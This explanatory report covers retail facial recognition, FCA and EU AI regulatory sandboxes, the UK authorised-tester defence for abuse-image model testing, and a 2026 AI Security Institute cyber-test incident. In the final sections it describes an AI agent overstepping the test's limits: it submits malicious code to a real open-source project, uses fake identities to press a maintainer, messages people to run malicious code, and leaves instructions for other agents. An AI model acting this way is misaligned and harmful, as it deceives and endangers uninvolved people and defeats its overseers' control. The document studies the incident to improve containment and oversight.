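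The Australian Retail Council attributes about 60% of retail crime to 10% of offenders, and says repeat offenders are up to four times as likely to be violent, according to Kelly (2026), in *Retailers welcome WA’s facial recognition tech trail*. These are a lobby group's figures, but they fit the reasoning behind a watchlist, which can only recognise people the shop already knows.

In a poll the council commissioned, 81% of Australians supported using face recognition to identify people who had threatened shop staff with a weapon. The question did not mention that the system also scans other customers. In the privacy regulator's own survey, 45% named the technology as one of the biggest privacy risks they face, up from 27% in 2023. Many people probably hold both opinions.

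John Pane, who chairs Electronic Frontiers Australia, told Information Age that cameras help to investigate crime but don't prevent it. That argument fits ordinary security cameras better than a watchlist, which can alert staff before anything has happened. His other objection, that the system treats every customer as a suspect, applies however well the system works. Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch calls the technology "privacy-invasive, unreliable, and fundamentally racist". The Rite Aid case supports him on reliability and gives reason to worry about racial bias, but the New Zealand results show that a shop can make far fewer mistakes than Rite Aid did.

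Shop workers have the most to gain if the system keeps violent people out. They also have to approach the people it flags, and Rite Aid's employees complained that many alerts from distant stores were wrong. Sulston warns that employers could use the cameras to time toilet breaks or monitor how fast staff work. Unions could ask retailers to rule this out in writing, and to leave violent offenders to trained guards or the police.

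Bunnings plans to bring the cameras to Victoria in mid-2027 and to the other states and territories later that year. For several months, only its South Australian stores will have them. If Bunnings publishes monthly incident counts for every state, covering the months before February as well as after, outsiders could check whether violence falls earlier in the states that get the cameras earlier.

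## Permission to test: regulatory sandboxes, authorised testers and government cyber tests

Foodstuffs tried face recognition in 25 shops, with a regulator watching, before deciding whether to use it more widely. Rob T. Lee's proposals include supervised trials for defensive AI in general. Governments already run several such schemes. Some relax financial or AI rules for a few months, and a new British law lets approved organisations do something that would otherwise be a serious crime. A permitted test can also affect people who never agreed to it, as a British government institute discovered in July 2026.

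### How the British sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator supervises the trial of a new system, sometimes with rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened one in 2016, which other countries later copied. Suppose a start-up has built a payment app that holds suspicious transfers, and wants to try it on real customers. Running a payment service requires the FCA's authorisation, and getting it is a long process for a product that may not work.

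The start-up first has to explain why it needs the sandbox. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, its case is stronger if the idea fits the existing rules badly and full authorisation would cost too much for a short test. A firm that already has its own FCA supervisor or a large compliance department is less likely to get in. A panel of senior officials then decides, and each successful applicant gets a case officer.

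The FCA can offer an informal opinion, formal guidance on how a rule applies to the firm, an authorisation restricted to the test, a waiver of a particular rule, or a letter promising to take no enforcement action. It can waive its own rules but not an Act of Parliament, so data protection law applies throughout. The letter protects the firm only from discipline by the FCA, and only while the firm keeps to the agreed plan. A customer who loses money can still claim against the firm. The FCA tells applicants in its guide that it will not endorse their business or look out for every regulation that might affect it.

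According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, firms normally test for around six months and send in a final report within three months of finishing. A firm with restricted authorisation then asks the FCA to lift the restrictions.

Getting into the sandbox can take longer than the test. In an earlier version of the same page, the FCA allowed two to three weeks for the first check, 8 to 12 weeks for the panel and 6 to 12 months for restricted authorisation. If these stages run one after another, the start-up waits between eight and fifteen months before it can hold a suspicious payment, and scammers can change their methods several times in that time. An established bank is already authorised and can usually try a new fraud model on its own customers without a sandbox.

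Companies that build fraud detectors often lack data, because banks can't freely hand over their customers' payment records. To help, the FCA began piloting a separate digital sandbox in late 2020, with fraud and scams as one of three themes. It gave developers synthetic data, invented records that imitate the patterns in real ones, so it did not have to relax any rule on customer data. A detector that works on synthetic data may still fail on real payments, especially against types of scam missing from that data.

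The FCA encourages sandbox applications that involve AI, and in 2025 it added two schemes specifically for AI. The Supercharged Sandbox, run with the chip maker Nvidia, gives firms computing power for early experiments. AI Live Testing is for firms that are nearly ready to use a system on customers, and NatWest, Monzo and Santander were among the first to join. Such firms already have supervisors and compliance staff, which would count against them if they applied to the older sandbox. They also have permission to operate, so they benefit mainly from the FCA's advice and scrutiny while the system runs.

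### More investment, but no evidence on fraud

The best-known study of the British sandbox, by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements in 2020, found that firms that entered went on to raise 15% more capital than firms that did not. Their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. Investors may have responded as much to the FCA's choice of firm as to anything the firm learned from its test.

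The consultancy Deloitte and the trade body Innovate Finance surveyed current and past participants in the FCA sandbox in 2018. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reported that the firms broadly supported the FCA's aims but that most found the authorisation process daunting. Deloitte's *A journey through the FCA regulatory sandbox* (2018) added that most start-ups underestimated the time and staff they would need to prepare a test while serving existing clients. This bears on the claim that rules favour large companies, since a scheme meant to lighten the burden still demanded work that small firms struggled to do.

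Neither study measured whether participants caught more fraud or wrongly stopped fewer customers, and nobody appears to have published one that did. The FCA could collect much of this data through the final report it already requires from every firm. It could ask firms testing fraud tools how many scams they caught, how many legitimate payments they held, and how much similar customers without the tool lost over the same months.

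### The EU's sandboxes are late

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer and a national authority agree on a plan for a sandbox trial. The authority cannot fine a developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but the developer remains liable for damage the trial causes to others. The Act also lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the project serves a substantial public interest, such as public safety, and they keep the data in a separate, protected environment. This permission may help a defender who lacks data more than protection from fines would.

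Every member state was supposed to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026. According to a count by the European Parliament's research service, cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), only Spain had one running in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox has taken 12 high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the duties on high-risk systems, also moved the sandbox deadline to 2 August 2027 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The European Parliament notes that the EU's AI Office may set up an EU-wide sandbox.

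The new deadline for opening sandboxes falls four months before the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027. A developer that enters a sandbox opened on the last permitted day would have only those four months to learn how to comply, and many trials last longer. But the delay can't yet have handicapped defenders much, because the duties that the sandboxes are meant to help with don't apply yet.

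Article 60 of the Act also lets developers test many high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, including systems for biometrics, public services and law enforcement, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The tester normally needs the informed consent of the people involved, and asking for it would spoil a test on suspected fraudsters. The Act makes an exception only for law enforcement.

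Banks have little reason to use either route for fraud detection, because the Act does not classify it as high-risk. A benefits agency has more to gain. In a sandbox, an outside examiner would have reviewed the Dutch tax authority's childcare model before the authority used it on thousands of families, and would probably have asked why it needed the applicants' nationality.

### When the test itself was a crime

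Financial firms complain that rules make testing slow and costly, but British law on child abuse images prevented one kind of safety test. Making such an image is a crime even if it is computer-generated. A company could find out whether its image generator would produce one only by prompting it to, and would commit the offence if the generator produced one. *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025), from CARE, a Christian charity that campaigns on social policy, reports that developers could not carry out this testing. They had to rely on filters they could not fully check, and might learn of a failure only when an offender exploited it.

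In November 2025 the government proposed a defence for "authorised testers". In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Hanson, the Home Office minister, told the opposition that it would also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. Technology companies and child protection charities can become testers and examine a model before release. Hanson told the House of Lords that the defence is for authorised persons (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025), so a company that runs the same test without authorisation still breaks the law.

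The government promised to have specialists in AI and child safety design the conditions, which must prevent testers from leaking illegal pictures and protect the people who see them. The NSPCC, a child protection charity, welcomed the change but objected that testing would remain optional for companies.

The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), it took effect on 29 June, though parts of a British Act can start on different dates. The defence protects only those the government has authorised, so a company should check that it has its own authorisation before running any test.

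The same Act makes it a crime to have an AI model optimised to produce abuse images. According to the government's factsheet on the Act (2026), these models were previously legal, although their output often contains the likeness of real children. The old law is the clearest example in these cases of a rule that restricted defenders and not attackers, because it stopped a company from checking its product but let an offender own a model built for abuse, as long as he had no abuse images.

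The Internet Watch Foundation removed 426 pieces of AI-made abuse material from the web between January and October 2025, Elizabeth Greenberg reported for the technology news site DIGIT. This was about double the number in the same period of 2024. In all of 2025, the foundation counted 3,440 AI-made videos, up from 13 in 2024. It can count only what its analysts find and recognise as AI-made, so it may miss the most realistic pictures.

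These totals don't show how many images came from mainstream generators whose makers would have tested them, so nobody can say how many an earlier change in the law would have prevented. An offender who runs an open-weight generator on his own computer can retrain it to remove its limits. Testing can still help against him if the maker does it before publishing the model.

### American companies still face the old problem

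American federal law has a much narrower defence. In 2025, someone charged with possessing abuse images could avoid conviction if they had fewer than three and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anybody else see them. This suits a person who receives a picture by accident, but it does not cover making one, and a useful test involves many attempts.

Some wholly invented images are lawful in the United States because the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban in 2002. Congress replaced it with narrower bans on obscene pictures and on computer images indistinguishable from photographs of real abuse. A tester can't know in advance which kind the model will produce, so a cautious company can't rely much on this leeway.

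Companies can test a model indirectly by checking whether it will make sexual images of adults and whether it can draw children. A model that does both deserves suspicion, but the test can't establish whether its filters would block sexual images of children. Many leading image generators come from American companies, and British authorisation doesn't protect those companies from prosecution in the United States. Such a company could ask an authorised British charity to test the model directly, but would have to avoid receiving the pictures. Its engineers could learn most of what they need from a count of successes and failures.

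### The British test that reached real people

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. To measure what a model could do for a capable attacker, the institute gives it a simulated computer network to break into, and the developer lets the institute turn off the public version's safeguards. Until the summer of 2026, the institute normally gave models internet access so they could download the tools a human attacker would use.

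The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what went wrong between 25 and 28 July. The institute ran 122 tests of seven models, and in ten of the tests an AI agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations.

| Model | Tests | Tests with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
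| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to get into the simulated network by the intended route. It worked out that one of the simulated machines sometimes fetched software from GitHub, a public code-sharing site (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*). It therefore submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test. When a maintainer objected, it rewrote the code and used invented identities to press for approval. It also messaged other people to get them or their AI tools to run malicious code.

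The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm. Another member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute concedes that in several cases human vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented success.

One agent also left public messages telling other agents working on the same problem how to use accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos tests therefore weren't fully independent, and nine out of 43 is an unreliable estimate of how often the model would do this on its own.

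The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the tests within an hour. The agents had been acting unnoticed since 25 July because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch tests as they ran. The institute had also misconfigured some tests, which made success within the rules look impossible to the agent when it was not. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents did similar things in some tests that gave them everything they needed.

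Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or deceive people. Deutscher reports that the institute had ruled out certain hacking methods, and that Mythos 5 followed the rules at first. The institute had thought that models trained to behave well would not need further instructions.

### Why the model continued

The institute and Anthropic both replayed the incident in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

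Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from the middle or later stages of the attack, it stopped on its own in 2% of replays. Adding evidence that the targets were real people raised this only to 5%. The institute likewise found that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the evaluation did not reduce the rate of attack. The researchers asked about harm in separate conversations, so the results don't mean that the model admitted the harm and then went ahead in each replay.

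Anthropic's researchers suspect "momentum", meaning that in a long task the model works from its own notes, and these notes and its earlier actions imply that somebody has approved what it is doing. The institute thinks the model may have been reasoning toward a conclusion that let it continue, but says it can't tell from the evidence whether the reasoning caused the attack or only justified it.

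In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in its models: this kind of motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A developer might prefer to blame the test and a tester the model, but both organisations accepted a share of the blame. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as real evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result.

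### What made permission workable or unsafe

The institute had the developers' permission to test their models and was free to attack its own network, but it had no permission from the maintainer. Foodstuffs also scanned shoppers who had not agreed to it, but New Zealand's privacy commissioner had already examined the plan with those shoppers in mind. The institute's report mentions no earlier review on behalf of outsiders such as the maintainer. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access but did not expect them to act against real people.

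Naming the testers made permission to test workable in Britain's new law on abuse images, because the danger there comes mostly from who holds the images. It helped much less with the cyber tests. Although the institute was about as trustworthy a tester as a government could name, the harm came from the system it was testing.

Limits on scope have to work even if the system ignores them. Ordinary programming can limit a payment app in the FCA's sandbox to a few hundred customers, but an AI agent with an open internet connection may find routes that nobody listed. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the institute says it had accepted this risk with weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough as they improved. It now says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

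Tests that are meant to be contained can still reach real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. An outside partner had built all four tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one case from January, which it found only in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test that was supposed to have no direct internet connection.

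Stricter containment can make tests less realistic and delay them. An agent that can't download tools may look less dangerous than it would be in a criminal's hands, and the government would then underestimate the threat. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most testing about two months later, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and revised how it designed them. Two months is a significant delay when companies release new models every few weeks, but it is small compared with the benefit of protecting strangers from the tests.

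Supervision was the weakest part of the arrangement. A firm in the FCA's sandbox answers to a case officer from outside the firm. The institute ran the test and was also the public body responsible for it, and it brought in METR, an independent evaluator, only after the incident. An outside reviewer could have asked beforehand why the agents needed access to the whole internet. The institute may also be in a poor position to make demands of the developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to require access to their models and depends on their goodwill.

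The schemes differ most over who pays when something goes wrong. Firms in the British and European sandboxes stay liable for the damage they do. After the July tests, the institute notified GitHub and the others affected and helped remove what the agents had left behind. If the maintainer had accepted the code, its users would have had to work out whether to claim against the institute, Anthropic or neither. A government that permits such tests could settle this beforehand by promising to compensate outsiders, which would also give its testers a financial reason to keep the agents contained.
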